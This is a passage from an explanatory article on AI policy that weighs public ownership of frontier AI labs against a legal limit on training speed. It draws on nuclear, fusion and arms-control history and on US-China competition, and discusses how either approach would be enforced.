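- An equal split of computing power would require the United States to give up its largest advantage. In November 2026 it instead tightened its rules on Chinese access to chips.
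- Researchers would take what they learned home, which would help either government run a secret project of its own.
- Washington accuses Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of stealing from American models. The Cairo Review thinks that even sharing a defensive version of Anthropic's Mythos with China would be "politically radioactive."

In 1946 an American committee proposed a form of joint ownership for nuclear technology, in which an international authority would own the world's uranium mines and run its dangerous nuclear plants. The committee thought that inspectors could not reliably police national plants, but that if the authority alone were allowed to run dangerous plants, any plant run by someone else would be a clear sign of cheating. The United States put a stricter version to the United Nations, but wanted controls in place before it gave up its bombs. The Soviet Union wanted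 the bombs gone first, and the plan failed.

Rival countries can own a laboratory together. At a meeting in Geneva in 1985, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to promote cooperation on fusion energy, which led to ITER, an experimental reactor in France. Its members are the United States, Russia, China, the European Union, India, Japan and South Korea. They didn't sign the founding agreement until 2006, and in 2024 the project moved the start of its main research to 2034. But fusion offered no quick military or commercial advantage, so the members lost little by waiting.

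### Would a common rule be enough?

A law can limit how fast companies train new AI models without giving the government any shares. In Gan's model, such a law removes most of the danger from a race among three companies. The model's results don't depend on who owns the companies, so a public owner without a foreign agreement would face the same foreign rival as a private owner.

The best argument for public ownership over a rule is that a rule would be hard to enforce. It would need a measure of progress, and OpenAI and Anthropic already disagree about how to measure it. Companies can also speed up in private before they release anything. A government that owns a laboratory can order it to stop without defining a limit that lawyers could dispute. The majority on the Nye Committee hoped to control arms makers in a similar way, through government ownership of their plants.

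Another weakness of rules is that companies help write them. Ackerman complains that Anthropic's draft AI bill would let regulators block a model only if it risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage.

But public ownership also creates an enforcement problem. Companies under a common rule have reason to report a competitor that breaks it, whereas a state monopoly has no domestic competitor to report it, and the government would have to punish its own violations. The Soviet Union owned all its biological laboratories and used them to break a treaty for almost two decades. Khanna would keep the state as a referee for this kind of reason, though a referee also needs the power to inspect the laboratories.

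An agreement with a foreign government would not settle the choice between private companies and a public project. A government could carry out the agreement by binding companies by law or by giving orders to a public project, and foreign inspectors would need access in either case. Public ownership might make the orders simpler, while separate companies would give inspectors more people with a reason to talk to them.

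Both options also depend on the same politicians. An administration that refuses to pass a speed limit because of China would have the same reason to keep its own laboratory running fast. Ownership helps most when a government wants to slow down and cannot make its companies obey. In September 2026 the leading American companies called for a slower pace and President Trump rejected it. Nationalizing the companies then would have given the decision to the government, which wanted to keep going.
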